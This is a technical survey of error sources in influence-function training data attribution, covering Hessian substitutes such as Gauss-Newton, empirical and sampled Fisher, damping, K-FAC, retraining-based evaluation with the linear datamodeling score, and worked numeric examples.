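# Approximation errors in influence-function attribution: Hessian proxies, unconverged checkpoints and random projection

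## Influence functions, their assumptions and how their errors are measured

Training data attribution is the study of how particular training examples affect what a trained model does. Researchers usually ask a counterfactual question: how would the model's output on some input differ if one example had been missing from the training set? Retraining without that example answers this directly but requires a full training run per example. An influence function estimates the same change from a single trained model, using only first and second derivatives of the loss.

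Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s to find which observations most affected a fitted model. The problems were typically small; one 1980 study had 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, gave the technique the form that machine learning now uses. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, cite an application to language models with 52 billion parameters. Nobody computes the exact formula at that size. Practitioners instead replace the second derivatives with a matrix that is easier to compute, use the parameters from wherever training stopped, and often compress the gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix with few rows (random projection). Each substitution adds its own error to any the exact formula already has.

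### From a reweighted loss to a formula

Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss of parameters $\theta$ on example $z$, and $J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$ for the average over $n$ training examples. Let $\hat\theta$ minimize $J$. Koh and Liang give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and ask where the minimum goes:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

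Setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ cancels the share of $z$ in the average, which is the same as removing it. The gradient of a smooth function vanishes at its minimum, so for every $\epsilon$ near zero

$$\nabla J(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

This is the stationarity condition, and the whole derivation consists of differentiating it with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon=0$:

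$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),\qquad H=\nabla^2J(\hat\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Solving for the derivative and taking a step of $-1/n$ gives the estimated change in parameters when $z$ is absent. The quantity of interest is usually some output $m(\theta)$, called the query, such as the loss on a test image. The chain rule turns the parameter change into a change in the query:

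$$m(\hat\theta_{-z})-m(\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla m(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Training on $z$ moved the parameters in the direction that lowers its loss, opposite to the training gradient on the right. Removing $z$ therefore shifts them back along the gradient. The inverse Hessian determines the size of this shift, which is larger in directions where the loss curves gently and smaller where it curves sharply. The query gradient then determines how much the shift affects the output in question.

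The derivation assumes, among other things, that the stationarity condition holds at $\epsilon=0$, so the gradient must be zero at the parameters used. Koh and Liang show that when it is not, the remaining gradient adds, to first order, the same displacement whichever example gets the extra weight. Comparisons between examples may therefore remain valid after early stopping, but this is not guaranteed.

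Solving for the derivative requires an invertible Hessian. If the Hessian is also positive definite, meaning the loss curves upward in every direction, the moving stationary point is a minimum rather than a saddle. Koh and Liang make the stronger assumption that the training loss is strictly convex everywhere, so it has only one minimum and a fresh training run must end there. Without strict convexity, the derivative describes how the minimum near $\hat\theta$ moves, but retraining may end elsewhere.

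The derivative describes an infinitesimal change in a training example's weight, but removing the example changes that weight by a fixed amount, so the approximation requires this change to be small. The chain rule also treats the quantity measured on the query as linear in the parameter change.

Influence functions also assume that the loss is smooth. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a kink, and computed influence with the derivatives at the kink set to zero. The formula considerably overestimated the effects of removing examples, because the second derivative does not reflect how close an example is to the kink. When they computed influence with a smoothed loss, keeping the trained weights unchanged, the correlation with actual retraining rose to 0.95. Many neural networks use activation functions with the same kind of kink.

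### Fitting a mean to three points

Suppose a model with one parameter $\theta$ is trained on the data points 1, 2 and 6 with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$. The optimum is the mean, 3. The second derivative of the average loss is 1, and the gradient for the point 6 is $3-6=-3$. The influence-function formula therefore predicts that removing 6 moves the optimum by $\frac13\cdot1\cdot(-3)=-1.0$. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is $-1.5$.

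| Point removed | Gradient at θ = 3 | Formula | True change | Formula ÷ (1 − 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +0.67 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.33 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 6 | −3 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Every condition on the model holds here: the gradient is exactly zero, the Hessian is positive, the loss is exactly quadratic and the query is $\theta$ itself. The only remaining source of error is the size of the step in $\epsilon$. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on the point 6, the optimum moves by $3\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$. The formula keeps $3\epsilon$ and drops the denominator, which equals $2/3$ at $\epsilon=-1/3$. Removing a point also removes its contribution to the curvature, but the influence function still uses the curvature of all three points, so the optimum moves further than the formula predicts.

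The missing factor is one minus the leverage. In a linear model, the leverage of an example is the share of its fitted value that its own label determines, here 1/3. For squared loss, dividing the influence estimate by one minus the leverage gives the exact effect of removing a single example. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) generalizes this correction. For each example, the method subtracts that example's curvature from the Hessian and then takes one Newton step, moving to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation. For logistic regression, the step reduces to the same division, with leverage $\hat y(1-\hat y)\,x^\top H^{-1}x$ for an example with features $x$ and predicted probability $\hat y$. $H$ is now a sum over the examples instead of an average.

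This correction matters more when there are more parameters per example. In unregularized least squares, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so with ten parameters and a million examples the average correction is one part in 100,000. With nearly as many parameters as examples, it is very large. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested logistic regression on fixed image, text and audio features, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The plain formula typically underestimated the effects of removal, while the rescaled one closely matched the results of refitting. On film reviews with 512 features, the two formulas agreed when the training set was large and diverged as it shrank. Strong regularization also brought their estimates closer together, because removing examples does not reduce the curvature that the penalty adds.

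The rescaling is exact only when a single point is removed. Removing both 1 and 6 leaves only the point 2, a change of $-1$, but the plain scores add up to $-1/3$ and the rescaled scores to $-1/2$.

The same three points show the error from linearizing a curved query. Suppose the query is the loss on a new observation at 2, $\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$. Removing 6 lowers this loss from 0.5 to 0.125, a fall of 0.375. The formula predicts a fall of 1.0, which would make the squared loss negative. Using the exact parameter change makes the linear prediction worse, a fall of 1.5, because the formula's underestimate of that change had offset part of the linearization error.

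### Why a network's Hessian is out of reach

The Hessian of a model with $p$ parameters has $p^2$ entries. For 100 million parameters, that is $10^{16}$ entries, or about 40 petabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang note that forming and inverting the matrix takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

But the formula uses the inverse only in the product $H^{-1}\nabla m$, called an inverse-Hessian-vector product. Each query needs only one such vector, because every training example's score is the dot product of that vector and the example's gradient. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector in roughly the time it takes to compute a gradient, without forming the full matrix, and iterative solvers build the inverse product from these multiplications. One such solver, LiSSA, starts from $t_0=v$ and repeats $t_j=v+(I-H)t_{j-1}$, estimating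 $H$ from one or a few random examples each time. With a curvature of 0.5 and $v=1$, the sequence computed with exact curvature runs 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, which is $1/0.5$. With a curvature of 0.001, the same recursion needs thousands of steps, so if it stops early, the result has not converged in directions of low curvature. For logistic regression on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, Koh and Liang got accurate results from ten repeats of 5,000 single-example steps, a total of 50,000 steps for 55,000 training examples.

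A network's Hessian $H$ may also have no usable inverse. Some directions in parameter space have zero curvature, and at parameters that are not a minimum, some have negative curvature. Damping addresses this by adding a positive constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal, so that $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ replaces $H^{-1}$. A direction with curvature $s$ is then multiplied by $1/(s+\lambda)$ instead of $1/s$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the multiplier for a direction of curvature 1 barely changes, from 1 to 0.99, while the multiplier for curvature 0.001 falls from 1,000 to about 91. If some directions have negative curvature, $\lambda$ must exceed the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue to make $H+\lambda I$ positive definite.

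Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that damping, besides being numerically convenient, amounts to adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$ to the reweighted problem. The damped score estimates how the parameters would respond if this penalty also held them near their current values. In the three-point problem, $\lambda=0.5$ shrinks the predicted change from $-1.0$ to $-0.67$. Many methods also replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that remains if the network is treated as linear in its parameters.

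### Retraining as the reference

The most direct way to check an influence score is to compare it with the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in a model output when the model is retrained without one training example. For convex models, influence scores predict this effect well. Koh and Liang took a misclassified test digit and selected the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on it. They refitted a logistic regression without each image in turn and found that the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

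They also tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged after 500,000 training steps and needed damping of 0.01. The correlation over the 100 most influential images was 0.86. This is less reassuring than it looks, because "retraining" here meant continuing from the existing parameters for another 30,000 steps without the image. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) warns that this procedure may measure the effect of extra training rather than that of the missing example, especially in a network that has not converged. The test also covered only the images with the largest predicted effects.

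A different problem with retraining a network from scratch is that two runs on identical data give different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as drawing a sample from a distribution over models determined by the dataset. A single leave-one-out comparison then compares one draw from each of two nearly identical distributions, so most of the difference can be due to chance. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reports that noise often dominates attribution values. In two of its image-classification settings, varying only the composition of the batches produced less of this noise than varying the initial parameters, and larger models amplified it.

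The obvious remedy is to average over many random seeds, which gives the expected leave-one-out effect, a difference between mean outputs. Measures based on averages can miss other effects of removing an example. In a one-dimensional regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal barely moved the average prediction but sharply increased the spread between runs. The main obstacle to measuring the mean effect is the computation required. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scaling attribution to larger models and datasets, measures it on the language model GPT2-small for 50 removed examples, using 50 seeds. Each seed also needs a run on the full data, so this takes 2,550 training runs. Within a seed, all runs share their initial parameters and batch partitions, and the removed example leaves its batch one short, so part of the randomness cancels in the comparison.

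Removing many examples at once is much more efficient than removing one. Suppose that single-example effects roughly add up, with typical size $a$ and random signs. The outputs of models trained on random halves of the data then vary with a standard deviation of about $a\sqrt{n}/2$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, that is about 110 times the effect of one example, while the retraining noise is about the same in both cases. A single removal would therefore need around 12,500 times as many seeds to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio.

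*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) turned subset retraining into the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the measure that most of the field now uses. The evaluator draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training set and trains a model on each. For a given query, the attribution method's prediction of a model's output is the sum of its scores for the examples in that model's subset, where a positive score means that including the example raises the output. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs across subsets, averaged over queries.

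The LDS compares only ranks, so it does not detect errors of scale. In the three-point mean example, training on pairs gives means of 1.5, 3.5 and 4, while the summed influence scores are $-1$, $+1/3$ and $+2/3$. The order is the same, so the LDS is 1, although every predicted departure from 3 is a third too small. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found a similar pattern in real data, where the predicted and actual effects of removing whole groups correlated well even when the absolute and relative errors were large. Their theory does not guarantee this in general, so the good correlations reflect properties of the datasets they used. A high LDS supports using influence scores to rank examples, but it is weak evidence for a claim that removing some batch of data would raise a test loss by a stated amount.

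Subsets do not get rid of noise altogether. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out its effect on the score. Let $\kappa$ be the variance of the output due to random seeds, divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. If the evaluator averages $R$ seeds per subset, the expected correlation shrinks from its noise-free value $\rho$ to

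$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\kappa/R}}.$$

This holds exactly for the Pearson correlation, and the rank correlation shrinks similarly if the data are roughly Gaussian. The researchers' median estimate of $\kappa$ was 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. With the customary five seeds, a perfect attribution method would therefore score about 0.77 on the image task, 0.98 with BERT and 0.96 with GPT-2. With one seed, the score on the image task would fall below 0.5. Adding subsets does not reduce the shrinkage.

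So an absolute LDS is hard to interpret without knowing how many seeds were used, and scores from papers with different protocols are hard to compare. Comparing methods on the same retrained models is safer, because the noise shrinks all the correlations for a given query by the same factor. Vary and colleagues also show that two seeds per subset are enough to estimate the noise and divide it out, which reproduces the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs.

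### Distance from the formula and distance from retraining

An influence score can be wrong in two ways. It can differ from the value the exact formula would give at the same parameters, with the true Hessian and uncompressed gradients. This error is a matter of numerical linear algebra, and measuring it doesn't require training a second model. The score can also differ from the result of retraining the model. This is the error most users care about, and measuring it takes hundreds or thousands of training runs.

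Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, report both for the same networks. For the exact formula they take an approximate inverse $\hat H^{-1}$, apply it to a training gradient $v$, multiply the result by the true Hessian and check how far it lands from $v$:

$$\frac{\lVert H\hat H^{-1}v-v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

They multiply by $H$ instead of comparing inverses because their Hessians are singular or nearly so and have no reliable inverse. For retraining they use the LDS with 100 subsets and 50 seeds per subset, which takes 5,000 training runs for each setting, on a dataset of 1,617 tiny images of digits.

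Bringing a score closer to the exact formula's value need not bring it closer to the true effect of removing a point. Suppose the curvature estimate in the three-point mean example were 2/3 instead of the correct 1. The predicted effect of removing 6 would then be $\frac13\cdot\frac32\cdot(-3)=-1.5$, which is exactly right. Correcting the curvature would restore the exact formula and its error of 0.5. The example is contrived, but approximations to a network's curvature also change the scores in ways that may offset the formula's own errors or add to them, and the algebra doesn't determine which.

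The larger reason is that, in a network, most of the gap to retraining seems to lie outside the numerical approximation. Bae and colleagues split the gap into five parts:

- the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the current parameters;
- the pull of the damping penalty;
- the effect of stopping before convergence;
- the error of linearizing the response to a removal;
- the error of the iterative solver.

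Across regression, image and language tasks, the top three terms accounted for most of the error. For most networks, linearization and solver error were at least ten times smaller, so a better solver reduces only a small term. The terms also trade off against each other, because less damping narrows the gap due to the penalty but makes the linear system harder to solve and lets the parameters move further from the region where linearization is accurate.

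In one set of MNIST experiments, influence estimates had almost no rank correlation with retraining from scratch, between $-0.08$ and $0.12$ over five architectures. The same estimates correlated at 0.81 to 0.99 (Pearson) with the proximal Bregman response function, a target that changes the loss on one example while keeping the network's outputs and weights close to the current ones. This is good evidence that the estimates accurately approximated something other than the effect of retraining. It is weaker evidence about how badly influence functions predict retraining, because each network had only 20 removals with one retraining each, and for single examples the randomness of training could explain a good part of the mismatch.

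## Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton or Fisher matrix

Damping strong enough to outweigh a network's negative curvature also makes directions of low curvature harder to tell apart. Most practical methods avoid this by dropping the part of the Hessian that can be negative, which leaves the Gauss-Newton matrix.

### Two sources of curvature

Let $f_i(\theta)$ be the vector of outputs that the network computes on training example $i$, and let $\ell(f_i,y_i)$ be the loss given the label $y_i$. In a classifier or language model, the outputs are logits, the scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities. Let $J_i$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Differentiating the average loss twice with the chain rule gives two terms:

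$$H=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top A_i J_i}_{G}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\sum_k e_{ik}\,\nabla^2 f_{ik}}_{R}.$$

Here $A_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and $e_{ik}=\partial\ell/\partial f_{ik}$ is the error on output $k$. For the loss $\frac12(f-y)^2$, the error is $f-y$. For cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, the error is the predicted probability of class $k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the observed class.

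The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ is the Hessian that the loss would have if the model's outputs changed linearly with the parameters. The remainder $R$ comes from the curvature of the outputs, so it is zero for a model that is linear in its parameters.

In any direction $v$, the curvature of $G$ is the average of $(J_iv)^\top A_i(J_iv)$, where $J_iv$ is the resulting change in the outputs. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, no term is negative, so $G$ is positive semidefinite. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a small damping term then makes $G$ invertible. $R$ need not be positive semidefinite, because the errors and the second derivatives of the outputs can each be positive or negative.

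### A network with two weights

The smallest network with a nonzero $R$ multiplies its input by two weights in turn, $u=w_1w_2x$. Set $w_1=w_2=x=1$, so that $u=1$, and use the loss $\frac12(u-y)^2$. The gradient of the output is $(1,1)$, its only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one, and

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=(1-y)\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}1&2-y\\2-y&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

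Using the output gradient $(1,1)$ for both the query and the training example isolates the effect of the curvature matrix. Along this direction, $G$ has curvature 2 and $H$ has curvature $3-y$. The squared length of the gradient is 2, so the Gauss-Newton score is $2/2=1$ and the Hessian score is $2/(3-y)$. When a matrix is singular, the score is the limit as damping goes to zero.

| Label y | Error u − y | Hessian curvature along (1,1) | Hessian score | Gauss-Newton score |
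|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The Gauss-Newton score does not depend on the label, because the label does not appear in $G$. The Hessian score doubles when the label moves from 1 to 2, grows without bound as the label approaches 3, and is negative beyond that. Heavy damping brings the two scores much closer together. At $y=4$ with $\lambda=10$, they are 0.22 and 0.17.

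The negative score requires negative curvature, which a minimum doesn't have. But the Gauss-Newton and Hessian scores can differ in sign even when all the Hessian's curvatures are positive. At $y=2.5$, for example, these curvatures are 0.5 and 1.5. For a query that depends only on $w_1$, a training gradient that points only along $w_2$, and damping of 0.5, the Gauss-Newton score is $-0.8$ and the Hessian score is $+0.25$.

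### When the discarded term is small

How small $R$ has to be depends on the direction, because the formula uses the inverse. Suppose $G$ has curvature 0.001 in some direction and $R$ adds $-0.002$. That would be negligible if the curvature were around 1, but here it changes the curvature to $-0.001$ and reverses the sign of that direction's contribution. With damping of 0.01, the same discrepancy only changes the inverse of the damped curvature from 91 to 111. Whether $R$ is negligible therefore depends largely on the damping.

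The usual reason for ignoring $R$ is that the errors multiply every term of it, and a well-trained network's errors are assumed to be near zero on every example. This is plausible for an image classifier that fits its training set almost perfectly, but it fails for a language model, because most text has several reasonable continuations. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that under cross-entropy, the length of the error vector lies between roughly $1-p$ and $\sqrt2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the observed token. An average loss of 2 nats per token corresponds to a geometric-mean probability of 0.135, and on a token with that probability the error vector has a length of at least 0.865.

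Large errors can still cancel. Suppose a context recurs ten times in the corpus, followed by one continuation seven times and another three times, and the model predicts them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The errors on the logit of the more common continuation are $-0.3$ seven times and $+0.7$ three times, which add up to zero. The second derivatives are the same each time because the context is the same, so this context contributes nothing to $R$. A language model whose probabilities matched the true frequencies everywhere would have an $R$ of zero on average over possible corpora. In an actual corpus, most long contexts occur once, so the errors have to cancel between different contexts, whose second derivatives differ.

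Reaching a minimum doesn't guarantee that $R$ is zero either. At a minimum, the errors sum to zero when weighted by the first derivatives of the outputs, but $R$ weights them by the second derivatives. In the two-weight network, the first and second derivatives happen to be proportional across examples, so $R$ is zero at any minimum where the network's weights are nonzero, however badly it fits individual examples. This proportionality does not generally hold in networks with many layers and outputs.

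Piecewise-linear activations give another, more limited reason for replacing the Hessian with $G$. In a plain feed-forward network with ReLU activations, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero, the output is piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer when the other layers are fixed. Away from the kinks, the second derivatives within a layer are therefore zero, so the within-layer blocks of $R$ are zero too, but the blocks that link different layers are not. In the two-weight network, for example, $R$ has zeros on the diagonal and $1-y$ off it. A method that keeps only within-layer curvature therefore adds no error by using $G$ in such a network, although it also discards the cross-layer blocks of $G$.

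Even this does not hold for transformers. Their attention layers apply a softmax, they normalize activations between layers, and they usually use smooth activation functions, so most within-layer blocks of $R$ are nonzero. The final layer's block is zero if the model does not reuse that layer's weights to embed its input, because the logits are then linear in those weights.

The remaining argument is that $R$ shrinks relative to $G$ as the network gets wider. Suppose $m$ of the two-weight units are placed side by side and their scaled sum is $u=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j a_jb_jx$, where $x=1$, every weight is $+1$ or $-1$, and the signs are chosen so that $u=1$. The output gradient has squared length 2 at any width, so the curvature of $G$ along the gradient is always 2. The eigenvalues of $R$ are $\pm|1-y|/\sqrt m$. With $y=4$, they are $\pm3$ for a single unit and $\pm0.03$ for 10,000 units.

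Width makes $R$ small enough for a modest $\lambda$ to outweigh, but $R$ still matters when the inverse is undamped. The wide network has 20,000 parameters, and $G$ has curvature in only one direction, so $R$ supplies all the curvature in the other 19,999. Without damping, the Hessian score for the output gradient is $2/(3-y)$ at every width, so at $y=4$ it is still $-2$. With damping of 0.1, well above 0.03, the Hessian and Gauss-Newton scores are 0.96 and 0.95.

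Language models are thousands of units wide, but the usual theoretical argument also assumes that the layers are scaled in a particular way and that the weights stay close to their random starting values. So for a language model with a loss well above zero, the small-error condition fails, the piecewise-linear condition holds for little more than the output layer, and width is a reason to expect a smaller $R$ but does not bound it. The better arguments for $G$ are that errors partly cancel and that it is numerically stable. A third is the observation by Bae and colleagues that the damped Gauss-Newton score estimates a response in which the model stays close to its current outputs and weights, rather than the effect of retraining. Researchers have to measure how much error the substitution introduces in a trained network.

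### Three matrices that share a name

Computing $G$ from its definition requires the Jacobian of every output, and a language model has one output for each vocabulary entry. Estimating the Fisher matrix by sampling avoids computing these Jacobians. For each training input, we draw a label from the model's predictive distribution and compute the loss gradient as though that label were the true one. We then average the outer products of these gradients over inputs and draws. Each draw takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. With softmax outputs and cross-entropy, the expected value of this average is exactly $G$. The same holds for the loss $\frac12(f-y)^2$ if the labels are drawn from a Gaussian with unit variance centered on the output.

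If a two-class model gives "yes" probability $q$, the error on its single logit is $q-1$ when the label is "yes" and $q$ when it is "no". Averaging the squared errors with the model's own probabilities gives the Fisher information, $q(1-q)^2+(1-q)q^2=q(1-q)$, which is also the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logit.

The empirical Fisher uses the observed label instead of a sampled one. This saves a backward pass, because an attribution method has to compute the observed-label gradients anyway. But the squared error then comes from only one label, so the empirical Fisher understates the curvature from confidently predicted examples and overstates it for examples whose observed label the model gave a low probability. If that probability was 0.99, the example's weight is 0.0001, but the curvature is 0.0099, which is 99 times larger. If it was 0.1, the weight is 0.81, which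 is 9 times the curvature of 0.09.

Fitting a mean to 1, 2 and 6 shows how using the empirical Fisher can change a score. The gradients at the optimum are 2, 1 and $-3$, so the empirical Fisher is $(4+1+9)/3=4.67$, whereas $H$ and $G$ are both 1. Replacing $H$ with the empirical Fisher shrinks the predicted effect of removing 6 from $-1.0$ to $-0.21$, even further from the true $-1.5$. The matrices differ because a loss of $\frac12(\theta-y)^2$ implies a noise variance of 1, while the residuals have a variance of 4.67. Dividing the loss by 4.67 corrects the implied variance and makes the Hessian and the empirical Fisher both 0.21.

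With one parameter the error is purely one of scale, but with more parameters the order of the scores can change too. Take two training examples under squared loss, with output gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and errors of 0.1 and 2, and a query with gradient $(1,1)$. Leaving out signs and the factor $1/n$, the scores are:

| Training example | Error | Score with Gauss-Newton | Score with empirical Fisher |
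|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 1 |

With the empirical Fisher, if one example alone determines the curvature in its direction, its score is inversely proportional to its error, so it looks more influential the better the model fits it. Damping limits this effect but doesn't necessarily remove it. With $\lambda=0.01$, example A still scores 6.7 and example B about 1.

The empirical Fisher approaches $G$ when the observed labels look like draws from the model's predictions and there are enough of them to average over. The errors in $R$ then cancel, so both matrices approach the Hessian. But a close fit does not improve the empirical Fisher. As the errors go to zero, $R$ vanishes and $G$ becomes exact, while every observed-label gradient, and therefore the empirical Fisher, shrinks to zero.

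Researchers in optimization had raised the problem before it reached data attribution. They use curvature matrices to rescale training steps, a procedure called natural gradient descent when the matrix is the Fisher. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) describes the empirical Fisher as "considerably less useful" than the true one for this purpose. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) argues that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture second-order information, that the conditions under which it approaches the Fisher and the Hessian are unlikely to hold in practice, and that it can have undesirable effects even on simple optimization problems. In optimization, a learning rate can compensate for an error in overall scale. Influence scores have no learning rate, so the objection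 is, if anything, stronger when they are used to predict how much an output will change. For rankings, only the distortions between directions matter.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain the difference between $G$ and the empirical Fisher by how the loss is split into an inner function and a convex outer function. Any such split gives a matrix of Gauss-Newton type, which is exact where the inner function is linear in the parameters. Taking the network as the inner function and the loss as the outer one gives $G$. Taking $\exp(-\text{loss})$ as the inner function and $-\log$ as the outer one gives the empirical Fisher. In the three-point problem, this second inner function is a bell curve around each data point, which has zero curvature only one standard deviation from its centre. The point 2 is exactly that far from the optimum and contributes the correct value of 1, but the points 1 and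 6 contribute 4 and 9.

### The case for observed labels

Yu and colleagues defend the empirical Fisher for language models. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts and checked whether attribution methods could find the documents that stated each fact. All their curvature estimates use observed labels. They argue that the curvature matrix enters the influence function by linearizing the stationarity condition of the training loss. Because that loss is cross-entropy on the observed tokens, they conclude that the curvature should be computed from those tokens too.

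The premise is right, but the derivative of the stationarity condition is the Hessian, not the empirical Fisher. Under cross-entropy, $G$ depends on the inputs and the model's probabilities but not on the observed labels, which affect the Hessian only through $R$. The empirical Fisher uses outer products of observed-label gradients, but these do not restore $R$. In the three-point problem, the derivative is 1 and the empirical Fisher is 4.67. The argument therefore supports using the Hessian of the observed loss, and the empirical Fisher only where the two are close.

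Yu and colleagues replace cross-entropy with the negative log-odds of the observed token when they compute the gradients for scoring. For methods that estimate the curvature separately from these gradients, they still base the curvature on cross-entropy, and they have good reason to, because that is the loss that training minimized.

The study did not test sampled labels, so its results cannot settle the matter. The choice could also matter in its setting. On one of the tasks, without distracting documents, the fine-tuned models answered every held-out query correctly once each fact had five or more documents, which suggests that they predicted the key tokens with high confidence. The empirical Fisher understates the curvature of such tokens. The damping for EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation of the curvature, was $10^{-12}$, too little to limit the effect of such errors.

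### A comparison on diffusion models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared observed and sampled labels on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. During training, the network receives an image with added noise and predicts that noise, and the loss is the squared error. The observed label is the noise actually added. To sample a label, the researchers add fresh Gaussian noise to the network's own prediction. Sampling avoids computing a Jacobian for 3,072 outputs, one for each value in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image.

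They trained a network with 38.3 million parameters on 5,000 images of cars and horses, then retrained it with five seeds on each of 100 random halves of the data, 500 models in all. The queries were 200 images generated by the model trained on the full dataset, and the quantity to predict was the diffusion loss on each. Neither matrix fits in memory at this size, so the researchers approximated each layer's block by a Kronecker product of two small matrices (K-FAC), in some versions with refitted eigenvalues (EK-FAC). They also tried two treatments of weights that the network reuses across image positions: "expand" handles the positions separately, and "reduce" adds them up first. The linear datamodeling scores, each at its best damping value, were:

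| Approximation | Sampled labels | Observed labels |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, expand | 0.267 | 0.252 |
| K-FAC, expand | 0.206 | 0.176 |
| K-FAC, reduce | 0.075 | 0.062 |

Sampled labels scored slightly higher in all three pairs. Each score has a standard error between 0.007 and 0.009, so the 0.015 gap for EK-FAC could be chance if the two scores were independent. But the scores share the same queries and retrained models, which probably makes the comparison more precise. Refitting the eigenvalues made a larger difference than the choice of labels, adding 0.061 with sampled labels and 0.076 with observed ones. For comparison, predicting the outcomes by retraining one model on each subset scored 0.503.

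The small gap is weaker evidence for the empirical Fisher than it first appears. With the "expand" treatment, K-FAC handles each noise draw separately before averaging, so the two versions differ only in the distribution of the labels. The usual empirical Fisher first averages an image's gradient over noise draws and then takes one outer product per image. Its rank here is at most 5,000, so it has zero curvature in almost all of the 38.3 million dimensions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that their factorization already fixes this problem. The linear datamodeling score is also unaffected by errors of scale, the most obvious failure in the three-point problem.

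The "reduce" version with observed labels does average over noise draws before forming its two small matrices, and its results fit this explanation. At the default damping of $10^{-8}$, its score fell from 0.062 to 0.006, while the score with sampled labels fell only from 0.075 to 0.068. The best damping value comes from a sweep over the retrained models, which a user without hundreds of them cannot repeat.

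The researchers also compared their recommended method, EK-FAC with sampled labels, against the diffusion version of TRAK, which uses the empirical Fisher in its usual form. Their method scored higher in every setting and needed less tuning of the damping. But TRAK also compresses the gradients by random projection instead of using Kronecker factors, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from sampling the labels.

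## Splitting curvature by layer and into Kronecker factors

Damping makes the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ invertible, but $G$ has as many entries as the Hessian, far too many to store for a large network. To reduce storage, K-FAC and EK-FAC drop all curvature that links different layers, then approximate each layer's block using a Kronecker product of two small matrices.

### What the cross-layer blocks measure

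Let $J_{i,k}$ be the columns of the Jacobian $J_i$ that belong to layer $k$, which describe how the outputs on example $i$ respond to that layer's weights. The block of $G$ that links layers $k$ and $l$ is

$$G_{kl}=\frac1n\sum_i J_{i,k}^\top A_i\,J_{i,l},$$

where $A_i$ again holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The block-diagonal approximation keeps the blocks with $k=l$ and sets the others to zero. Hong and colleagues interpret the discarded blocks as measuring how similarly two layers move the model's outputs. Without them, each layer's block can be inverted separately. With $L$ layers of equal size, this cuts storage by a factor of $L$ and the work of inversion by $L^2$.

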